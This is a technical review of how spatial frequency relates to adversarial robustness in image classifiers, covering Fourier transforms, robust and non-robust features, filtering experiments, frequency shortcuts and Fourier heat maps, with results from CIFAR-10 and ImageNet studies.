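# Spatial frequency and adversarial robustness: which image features are predictive and which are fragile

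## Background: images as sums of waves, and features that are useful but fragile

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image, measured in cycles per image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark field has a low frequency, while fur, grass and photographic grain have high frequencies. Any digital image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "frog" or "truck", and it can use waves of any frequency as evidence. Ordinary classifiers have almost no adversarial robustness, which is the ability to stay correct when someone changes the image by a small amount chosen to cause an error.

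Spatial frequency matters to adversarial robustness because the fine detail in photographs is mostly faint, so a change too small for a person to notice can still swamp it. Researchers dispute how much of the fragility of classifiers this explains. Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, with 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images that researchers usually crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

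### Writing an image as waves

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns a grid of pixel values into a grid of wave strengths. For an image X with N × N pixels it is

F(u, v) = Σ X(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixels (a, b). The whole numbers u and v count how many cycles the wave completes along each side of the image, and its spatial frequency is √(u² + v²). Each coefficient F(u, v) is a complex number: its magnitude gives the wave's amplitude and its angle gives the phase, that is, where the crests lie. A row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 cycles, a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly. For colour images, researchers transform the red, green and blue channels separately.

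Dividing the coefficients by N makes their sum of squares equal to that of the pixel values. A perturbation therefore has the same Euclidean length in pixels and in waves, and the arithmetic at the end of this section relies on that.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) also represents an image as a sum of waves, but it uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers. The DFT treats the image as a repeating tile, with its right edge touching its left, and any mismatch between the edges shows up as spurious high frequencies. The DCT treats the image as mirrored at its edges, which mostly avoids this problem. The JPEG format applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. DCT indices count half cycles, so index 10 along one side means five cycles, which can cause confusion when comparing results across papers.

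Filtering an image in this form means setting some coefficients to zero and transforming back. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) keep a square of coefficients of width B, centred on the lowest frequency for a low-pass filter and on the highest for a high-pass filter. On a CIFAR-10 image, a low-pass filter with B = 3 leaves 9 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel. These represent the mean brightness and four waves with at most one cycle along each side, so the result is a blur of colour. Other researchers use a circle instead of a square, so a "high-frequency band" may cover different frequencies in different studies.

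### Photographs are strong in low frequencies and weak in high ones

Across photographs of very different scenes, amplitude falls with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f^α. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for α, with a peak at 1.2. Power is amplitude squared, so its exponent is twice as large. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a power exponent close to 2, and so an α close to 1, over a more than tenfold range of frequencies in 128 × 128 patches from a standard set of photographs. A wave of 16 cycles has a sixteenth the amplitude of a one-cycle wave if α is 1, and about a twenty-eighth if α is 1.2.

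*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts how Ruderman and Bialek photographed a state park in New Jersey and found that power fell with spatial frequency f as 1/f^(2−η), with η = 0.19. The pattern persisted when Ruderman reduced every greyscale picture to pure black and white, with η rising only to 0.20. The usual explanation is that scenes have similar statistics at every magnification. For example, tree trunks contribute coarse structure and leaves contribute fine structure, but from closer up the leaves look larger and contribute coarse structure, much as the trunks did.

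The strength of each single wave falls steeply with frequency, but there are many more fine waves than coarse ones. Doubling f roughly quadruples the number of coefficients in the band between f and 2f. If power per coefficient falls as 1/f², each such band therefore holds about the same total power. High-frequency content is spread thinly over many coefficients, but networks can still use it to classify images, as Yin and colleagues showed with heavily high-pass-filtered images.

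Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel, has equal expected strength at every frequency. It counts as high-frequency noise only by comparison with photographs, which have most of their strength at low frequencies.

### The frequency of an image and the frequency of a function

"Frequency" also refers to a second quantity, which papers often conflate with the first. A trained network maps images to scores, and these can change quickly or slowly as the image changes. *Frequency Principle* (2019) distinguishes the "image frequency", the rate of change across neighbouring pixels, from the "response frequency", the rate of change of the output with respect to the input.

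A classifier can depend on high image frequencies and still have a low response frequency, or the reverse. If its score is proportional to the strength of the pixel-by-pixel checkerboard in an image, it depends on the highest possible image frequency. But the score is a straight-line function of that strength, so its response frequency is about as low as a function's can be. A score that rises and falls many times as the overall brightness increases has a high response frequency, even though overall brightness has an image frequency of zero.

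Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, so it concerns response frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of a single variable, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had up to ten times the amplitude. They also found that the slow components were more "robust" to random changes in the network's weights, which is different from robustness to changes in the input.

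Some papers, such as *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), apply "frequency principle" and "spectral bias" to both image frequency and response frequency. The two are connected, though. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs blurred the labels of CIFAR-10 training images by an amount that rose and fell as an image moved along one chosen wave. They held the response frequency of this pattern fixed and varied the image frequency of the wave. Networks learned the pattern most readily along waves of low, but not zero, image frequency. The spectrum of photographs may therefore affect which directions a network learns along, but spectral bias by itself gives no reason to expect a network to ignore fine detail. From here on, "frequency" without qualification means spatial frequency in the image.

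### Adversarial perturbations, attacks and training

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters a network's prediction. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on different images. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as an input that is very close to a natural one but receives a wrong answer.

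Two measures of a perturbation's size are standard. The l2 size of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²), and the l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, common limits are 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 (about 0.03) in l-infinity. An l2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 0.009, a little over two of the 256 brightness levels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74. An l2 limit allows an attacker to add equally strong waves at any frequency, and an l-infinity limit nearly does, whereas the photograph's own waves get much weaker as frequency rises.

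Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how badly the network's output fits the true label. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), changes every pixel value by ε in a single step, raising or lowering it according to the sign of the gradient. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's explanation is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so thousands of tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change.

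Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL)),

where L is the loss, α the step length and Π the operation that moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step leaves the allowed region. For an l2 limit, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. On that evidence they argued that an attack which uses only gradients is unlikely to find anything much worse than PGD does. It is an empirical argument, and rare, much worse perturbations could exist.

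Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on ordinary images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimize over θ: E[ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training uses PGD to perturb each batch of images against the current network, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch. In 2017, the network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack with the l-infinity limit of 8/255. The same design reached 95.2% on unperturbed images after standard training. Later networks do better, but adversarial training still tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

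### Useful features, robust and non-robust

A network that generalizes well to new photographs can fail on imperceptibly altered ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace much of this failure to the data. In their account, photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse, and standard training does not penalize a network for using them.

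Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from images to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ: on average it agrees with the label.
- It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[inf over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ: it still agrees on average after an attacker has done the worst to every image.
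- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero and is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then turn the agreement into disagreement.

Robustness in this sense is defined relative to a particular set of permitted perturbations, so a feature can be robust at an l2 limit of 0.25 and non-robust at 0.5.

Nobody can list the features of a large network and sort them by these rules, so Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data. For the first experiment, they took an adversarially trained network and recorded its internal representation of each CIFAR-10 training image, meaning the numbers that feed its last layer. For each recorded representation, they started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until the network's representation of it matched the recorded one. They gave the new image the label of the image whose representation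 it matched. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, the new image in principle carries only the class information that the adversarially trained network uses. They then trained a new network on these images with standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network's representations.

| Training data and method | Unperturbed test images | l2 attack, 0.25 | l2 attack, 0.5 |
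|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network's representation, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt from a standard network's representation, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was not trained on adversarial perturbations, yet it classifies nearly half the test images correctly under an attack that reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to 4.49%. Changing only the training data removed much of the fragility, though the network is still far less robust than one trained adversarially.

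The second experiment tested whether non-robust features suffice for learning. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD with an l2 limit of 0.5 to push each CIFAR-10 training image toward a target class, as judged by a standard network, and relabelled the image with that target. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of frogs labelled "truck". When the targets were drawn at random, a new network trained on this set still scored 63.3% on the original, correctly labelled test images, where guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, each class always received the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content was consistently associated with the wrong label, and the network scored 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

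The stricter version, with fixed labels, is the better evidence, because a small push toward a random target can also leave a faint trace of *robust* features that agrees with the new label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 with the random labels and 6.81%, below chance, with the fixed ones. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) Leaked robust features therefore explain part of the random-label result, but not the 43.7% reached with the fixed labels. The network that reached 43.7% could have learned the shifted labels from the visible content, but its predictions matched them on only 16.2% of test images.

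These results do not show that every adversarial perturbation exploits a useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist. Their experiments also do not show what the non-robust features look like, and the design does not single out a frequency band.

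### One coefficient under attack

A toy calculation shows why frequency is nevertheless a natural place to look. *It is an illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose a classifier sees a single wave coefficient c, which equals μ·y plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise stands for everything that makes images of the same class differ. The classifier answers with the sign of c, and it is right whenever the noise fails to outweigh μ. Its accuracy is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε, all spent on this wave, can shift c by ε toward the wrong side. Accuracy drops to Φ((μ − ε)/σ). With ε = 1:

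| Coefficient | μ | σ | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 10 | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Faint | 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The faint coefficient is the better predictor, but its accuracy collapses under the attack. A coefficient's usefulness depends on the ratio of μ to σ, whereas its robustness depends on how large μ is compared with ε. If μ and σ for the faint coefficient were both 20 times larger, its unperturbed accuracy would still be 97.7%, but the same attack would lower it only to 96.4%.

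The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. Scaled to unit variance, the strong coefficient has a usefulness of 0.71 and a worst-case usefulness of 0.64, while the faint one has 0.89 and −0.89. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives the general rule that a linear feature's worst-case usefulness equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. For a single wave under an l2 attack, the penalty is ε divided by the coefficient's typical (root-mean-square) size. If typical size falls as 1/f, as it roughly does in photographs, the penalty grows in proportion to f, so it is sixteen times as large for a wave of 16 cycles as for a wave of one cycle.

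The rule is about faintness, and frequency matters only because high-frequency coefficients are usually faint. A strong high-frequency pattern, such as bold stripes, could be robust, and a slight tint over the whole image could be fragile. Faintness also doesn't make a coefficient informative. Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, and the high-frequency features were less robust and also less useful. No single feature in the plot resembled the faint coefficient in the table.

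Goh built a useful, non-robust feature by adding up many weak ones. The toy model shows how this works with 100 independent coefficients, each with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25. Any one of them gives 57.9% accuracy, barely better than chance. Their sum, divided by 10 to keep its direction at unit length, has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the same as the faint coefficient in the table. It is therefore 97.7% accurate, but only 2.3% accurate under an attack with the same total budget of 1. Fine detail in photographs is spread thinly over a great many coefficients, which could plausibly combine into features of this kind.

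## How much class information each frequency band carries

Two groups removed nearly all frequencies above seven cycles along each side of CIFAR-10 images, leaving about a quarter of the coefficients. One group's network classified 92% of the filtered images correctly, and the other's classified 27%. The first network had trained on filtered images and the second on ordinary ones, so the results do not conflict. Filtering experiments come in three designs, and the same band can appear informative in one and useless in another.

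| Training images | Test images | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Filtered | Whether the band holds enough class information for a network to learn from |
| Filtered | Full | Whether what a network learns from the band alone carries over to ordinary images |
| Full | Filtered | Whether an ordinary network can do without the deleted frequencies |

### The original experiment

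This line of work began with Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, who wanted to explain why networks do so well on new photographs and so badly on adversarial ones. They suspected that networks learn superficial statistics common to the training and test photographs, rather than what the objects look like. To test this they needed images with altered statistics that people could still recognize. One of their filters kept the frequencies up to 11 cycles, about 37% of the coefficients in a CIFAR-10 image. The other deleted a random tenth of the coefficients, the same ones in every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version of the data and tested it on all of them:

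| Training images | Full test images | Low-passed test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.78% | 76.63% | 88.74% |
| Low-passed | 93.65% | 92.93% | 82.91% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.53% | 65.81% | 94.10% |
| All three | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% |

The table contains all three designs. A network trained and tested on low-pass filtered images scores 92.93%, so the filter removes very little of the class information. The ordinary network still loses 18 points on the same images. Missing information can account for about two of those points, and the rest comes from the network's response to a kind of image that was absent from its training. The random filter also removes almost no class information, since a network trained with it scores 94.10%, yet the ordinary network loses six points on images filtered this way.

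Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 narrowed the ordinary network's gap only from 20 points to 18. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Jo and Bengio used a much harsher low-pass filter, with a radius of 4.25 cycles, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell only from 98.12% to 91.69%.

Jo and Bengio concluded that networks learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Their results are better evidence that networks learn surface regularities than that they fail to learn abstract concepts. The networks clearly depend on the statistics of their training images, but training on all three versions nearly closes the accuracy gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this teaches a network anything more abstract, and compare it to adversarial training, which protects against the attacks used in training but not necessarily against others. Accuracy alone can't show whether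 the network has learned something more abstract.

### Filtering both sets: is the information there?

Yin and colleagues used the most extreme filters in this design, training and testing networks on severely filtered ImageNet images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images look like simple blobs of colour, but a network still classified more than 30% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. With only high frequencies left, accuracy was about 50%, although the images are nearly invisible to people, as one would expect from the spectrum of photographs. To make these images visible in print, Yin and colleagues had to subtract each image's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

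Milder filters show that most of the usable information is in the low frequencies. On ImageNet, a low-pass filter that kept only the lowest 4% of the coefficients reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, deleting the highest 78% of the coefficients reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%, while deleting only the lowest 6% reduced it to 93.8%. Each low-frequency coefficient therefore contributes far more to accuracy, on average, than each high-frequency one. Yin and colleagues likewise found that accuracy falls much faster as a filter removes low frequencies than as it removes high ones.

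These percentages are not shares of a total, because the network restricted to low frequencies and the one restricted to high frequencies can both classify the same photograph correctly. A frog's outline and its skin texture, for example, both indicate a frog. A band that supports 50% accuracy by itself may therefore add almost nothing to the other bands. A low score also doesn't prove that a band has no class information, since it reflects only what one network extracted with one training method.

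### Filtering only the training images: does it transfer?

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each CIFAR-10 image into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at a radius of r cycles. They trained a separate network on each set of parts and tested both networks on the original images.

| Radius r | Trained on frequencies up to r | Trained on frequencies above r |
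|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so most of the networks trained on high frequencies had learned nothing that worked on full images. Yet all of them reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on their own training images.

This need not contradict the 50% that Yin and colleagues obtained from high-passed ImageNet images, because their network was also tested on high-passed images. The networks in the table were not given full images until the test. To see why that matters, suppose a simplified classifier's score is a weighted sum of wave coefficients. Gradient training changes the weight of a wave only if that wave is present in the training images. High-passed images contain no low-frequency waves, so the weights for those waves keep their random initial values. On a full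 image, these random weights multiply the strongest waves, and the result can outweigh whatever the classifier has learned about fine detail.

The reverse case is much milder because the random weights of a classifier trained on low-passed images apply to faint, high-frequency waves. If power falls as 1/f², the waves within 12 cycles of a 32 × 32 image hold about seven times the power of all the others, even excluding mean brightness. At a radius of 4, the waves inside and outside have about equal power, and the network trained on high frequencies had its best result there, 20%.

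Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered training images to the standard range of pixel values, which amplified faint detail. The same patterns were then much weaker in the full test images than in training, which probably made the transfer even harder.

The scores for low-frequency training also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues' network reached 75% when trained on frequencies within a radius of 12, whereas Jo and Bengio's, trained on frequencies up to 11 cycles, reached 94% on full images. Some of this difference comes from the general training method, since Wang and colleagues' ordinary network scored 85.6%, against 94.8% for Jo and Bengio's. But low-pass training still lowered Wang and colleagues' score by about ten points, compared with about one for Jo and Bengio's. The rescaling may explain part of the remaining difference, although neither paper tests this.

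Wang and colleagues take the table as evidence that low-frequency patterns are more "generalizable", and use this to explain the order in which networks learn. After one pass through the training data, their ordinary network already classified about 40% of the training images correctly from the frequencies up to 4 cycles. The results with both sets filtered suggest that low frequencies probably are more useful here. The table alone does not show this, because a band full of class information would also score near 10% if the returning low frequencies disrupted the network's predictions.

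### Filtering only the test images: does this network use it?

The 27% at the start of this section comes from *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020). They kept the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 DCT coefficients in each CIFAR-10 image, which cover frequencies up to 7.5 cycles along each side. A network trained on full images classified 27.45% of these filtered images correctly.

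The low frequencies in CIFAR-10 carry enough class information for about 90% accuracy, although the ordinary network came to depend on the deleted frequencies as well. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a second network from scratch on low-passed images only, and it scored 89.67% on the original test images, about three points below the ordinary network. They also continued training the ordinary network on low-passed images for a few epochs, after which it scored 90.79% on the originals.

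In their explanation, a network places its decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where its answer changes, along every direction that helps to separate the training classes, which for CIFAR-10 includes high-frequency directions. Deleting an image's high frequencies moves it along those directions, often across a boundary. A person sees the low-passed image as the same picture with less detail, but the network receives the original plus a large perturbation, the negative of its fine detail. Training on low-passed images does not lead a network to place boundaries along those directions, so restoring the detail has little effect on its answers. Whether such a network also resists adversarial perturbations is a separate question. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, low-pass training did not reduce accuracy, which is consistent with their other evidence that networks trained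 on MNIST use mainly low frequencies.

Filtering the test images therefore measures how much the network relies on a frequency band. It also mixes two effects, because filtering both removes evidence and makes the input unfamiliar to the network. Retraining on filtered images, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did, is the natural way to separate them.

For some images, the network classifies the high frequencies correctly but not the low ones. Wang and colleagues show eight such images from the CIFAR-10 test set, each split at 12 cycles. The network correctly classifies the full image and the barely visible high-frequency part, but misclassifies the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person.

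These images are a selected minority. In *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, a blog post about the paper, Wang (2020) puts their number at about 600, which would be 6% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. He argues that networks end up using a mixture of high and low frequencies because nothing in ordinary training encourages them to use low frequencies alone. He also states that he is not claiming networks tend to pick up high frequencies.

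The high-frequency part could be noise that happens to change the network's answer. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the images using singular value decomposition, a standard denoising tool that separates an image's dominant patterns from its minor ones. Far fewer images then behaved like the eight examples. Wang and colleagues infer that the network's signal is more than random noise, which is plausible, though the comparison does not identify the signal.

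Object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them, shows a similar dependence. A detector trained on full photographs reached a mean average precision, the usual score for this task, of 35.6%. It scored 27.5% on the frequencies up to 128 cycles, an unsurprising drop because small objects blur away, and 10.7% on the remaining frequencies. In 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs, however, the detector recognized some objects better after the filter had removed the fine detail, often for no reason that a person could see.

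Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from images of this kind. Their Corollary 1 assumes that people judge an image by its low-frequency part alone, and that the network classifies some image x differently from its low-frequency part x_l. Under the first assumption, x and x_l have the same correct label, so if the network classifies x correctly, it must misclassify x_l. It therefore cannot be both accurate on x and robust to every change of size up to ε when ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l.

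The argument is valid, but it covers only large perturbations. Suppose the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2, and power falls as 1/f². Removing all frequencies above 12 cycles per image then changes the image by about 4 in l2 norm, eight times the common limit of 0.5. The proof also doesn't depend on frequency, since it works for any two images that share a correct label but that the model classifies differently. The corollary shows that relying on invisible detail reduces robustness, but not that it causes the failures at the small perturbation sizes used in standard attacks.

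### Frequency shortcuts

Work on *frequency shortcuts* undermines the division drawn so far between reliable low frequencies and suspect high ones. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what makes the object what it is, such as a photographer's tag that appears mostly on pictures of horses. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a particular class.

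In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) first built artificial datasets in which they controlled which frequencies were useful for classification. They divided the spectrum into four bands and made four classes of image. One class contained waves from a single band, and the others drew on several bands. Networks learned the single-band class first, within the first 500 training steps, whether its band was the lowest or the highest. Networks therefore learn low frequencies first only when those frequencies make the classes easiest to tell apart.

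For photographs they used ten ImageNet classes. They deleted one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss of an ordinary network rose. Then they kept only the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect and tested the network again. This is filtering of the test images, with a separate filter for each class. The results for an 18-layer network varied widely:

| Class | Correct, full images | Correct, 5% of frequencies | Other images wrongly given this class, 5% of frequencies |
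|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Wagon | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters because a network might label any image passed through the zebra filter "zebra". Wang and colleagues infer a shortcut when a class has both many correct answers and many false ones, as zebra and container ship do. The zebra shortcut uses texture, and the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes a zebra. Other shortcuts use shape. After training on images with altered textures, the network recognized 98% of Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies, but it also gave that label to 55% of the other images under the same filter.

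A shortcut can make a network look better or worse than it is, depending on which new images are used to test it. The group collected drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of related objects, using horses in place of zebras and fishing vessels in place of container ships. The same network gave the expected label to 43% of the fishing vessels, above its average of 37%, but to only 3% of the horses. The 3% is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because a horse without stripes is not a zebra and the network had no "horse" label to choose.

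Deleting frequencies one at a time misses those that carry the same cue, because removing any one of them has little effect. It would also have taken nearly a year of computing on the full ImageNet. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) tests random combinations of frequencies instead. The search starts with large patches of the spectrum, keeps the combinations that give the lowest loss for a class, and repeats with smaller patches inside them. Each of the six rounds keeps 60% of what remained, which leaves about 5%. On the ten-class set, the frequencies found this way gave 88% accuracy for airliners and 90% for oxen, compared with 8% and 2% for those found by the old method.

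On the full ImageNet, the most extreme case was the class "window screen". An 18-layer network recognized 66% of the full images in this class and 94% of those reduced to the chosen frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on those frequencies for this class. However, keeping a few scattered frequencies can leave a mesh-like pattern on any picture, which the network may mistake for a window screen. Their criterion is based only on correct answers for the class, so it cannot rule this out as a false-positive rate could.

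Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with noise, blur or bad weather, where texture largely survives. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions. They were also more robust to the one-step fast gradient sign attack at 4/255, and the authors suggest that simple shortcut features can resist adversarial noise. The evidence is limited, because these classes were easier for the networks to begin with and the attack is weak. Still, it is a reason not to treat "shortcut" and "non-robust feature" as synonyms.

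*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest case against trusting low frequencies. It covers tasks in which the class depends on fine texture rather than an object's outline: classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, and telling AI-generated pictures from photographs. Removing the lowest DCT frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, when it ought to have lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. In the ground-type experiments, a 50-layer network averaged 69.0% accuracy on full images across six training settings. Removing one coefficient per colour channel, the one that records the image's average colour, raised this to 76.0%.

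Deleting data cannot add information about the class, so the gain must come from training. When the average colour is available, the network uses it and learns less from the texture. When Şirin and colleagues left the training images intact and deleted one frequency component at a time from the test images, the lowest component contributed the most to accuracy on the ground task, 28%. The ordinary network therefore relied most on a component even though training without it gave higher accuracy. Şirin and colleagues attribute such cues to shading, camera effects and backgrounds. The gain also confirms that accuracy with both sets filtered is only a lower bound on the information present, since even the unfiltered accuracy was well below what the images allowed.

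The result depends on the task and the network. On CIFAR-10, the same treatment raised accuracy by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3% between runs. On the fabric images, two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, did worse after the deletion. Large pretrained networks also differed on the ground images when the researchers trained only a final layer on them. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, gained up to 1.5%, while its larger successor DINOv3 stayed level at first. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, lost accuracy sharply.

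Relying on these cues also made the networks fragile under ordinary disturbances. Fog, which changes mostly the low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from training and test images recovered up to 40%. Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, barely affected the networks trained on full images because they made little use of that detail.

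## How sensitivity to each frequency is measured, and what ordinary networks show

Filtering shows which frequencies a network can do without, but not how small a change at each frequency is enough to mislead it. To find that out, researchers leave the image whole and add waves or noise to it, or calculate how the network would respond if they did. They have used six main measures:

| Measure | Procedure | Result for each frequency or band |
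|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | Add one wave of fixed size | Error rate |
| Spectrum of adversarial perturbations | Run an ordinary attack and transform the perturbation | Strength of the perturbation |
| Band-confined attack | Run an attack that may use only one band | Accuracy under attack |
| Margin | Search one band for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Size of that perturbation |
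| Fourier sensitivity | Differentiate the loss with respect to each wave | Share of the squared gradient |
| Critical band masking | Add random noise in one band at several strengths | Noise strength that lowers accuracy to 50% |

Some of these perturbations are large and random, while others are small and target one network's weaknesses. The measures can therefore rank the same frequencies differently, and they appear to do so on ImageNet.

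### Fourier heat maps

Each point on a Fourier heat map represents one frequency, and its colour shows the network's error rate on images with a single wave of that frequency added.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for testing single waves. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image. If the input is a wave and the image wraps around at its edges, the output is a wave of the same frequency, shifted and made stronger or weaker. In a stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear between them, the input with the largest effect for its size is therefore a single wave. Layers that shrink the image mix frequencies, so the most effective input becomes a sum of a few waves. Real networks are nonlinear, so this is a reason to test single waves but not a proof that they will fool a network.

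For each frequency, Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to all three colour channels of a batch of images. They recorded the fool ratio, the share of images for which the network's prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changing by more than 10/255, the most effective wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, depending on the network. Random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20/255, a single wave changed 62% to 76% of predictions across four networks, compared with 15% to 20% for noise. The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones.

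Yin and colleagues define the perturbed image as

X̃ = X + r · v · U(i, j),

where U(i, j) is a wave with an l2 norm of 1, v is the size of the perturbation, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They set v to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. On both datasets, the standardly trained network was highly sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves of size 15.7 lowered ImageNet accuracy to less than 30%, and some of size 24 lowered it to less than 10%, although people could still tell what the pictures showed.

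Yin and colleagues define U for a single colour channel and perturb every channel independently, so the norm v applies to each channel rather than to the whole image. The typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value is therefore v divided by the image's width in pixels, and the wave's peak is √2 times that.

| Dataset | Norm per channel | Typical change per pixel value | Crest of the wave | Norm over three channels |
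|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.125 (32 of 255 levels) | 0.18 (45 levels) | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | 15.7 | 0.070 (18 levels) | 0.10 (25 levels) | 27.2 |

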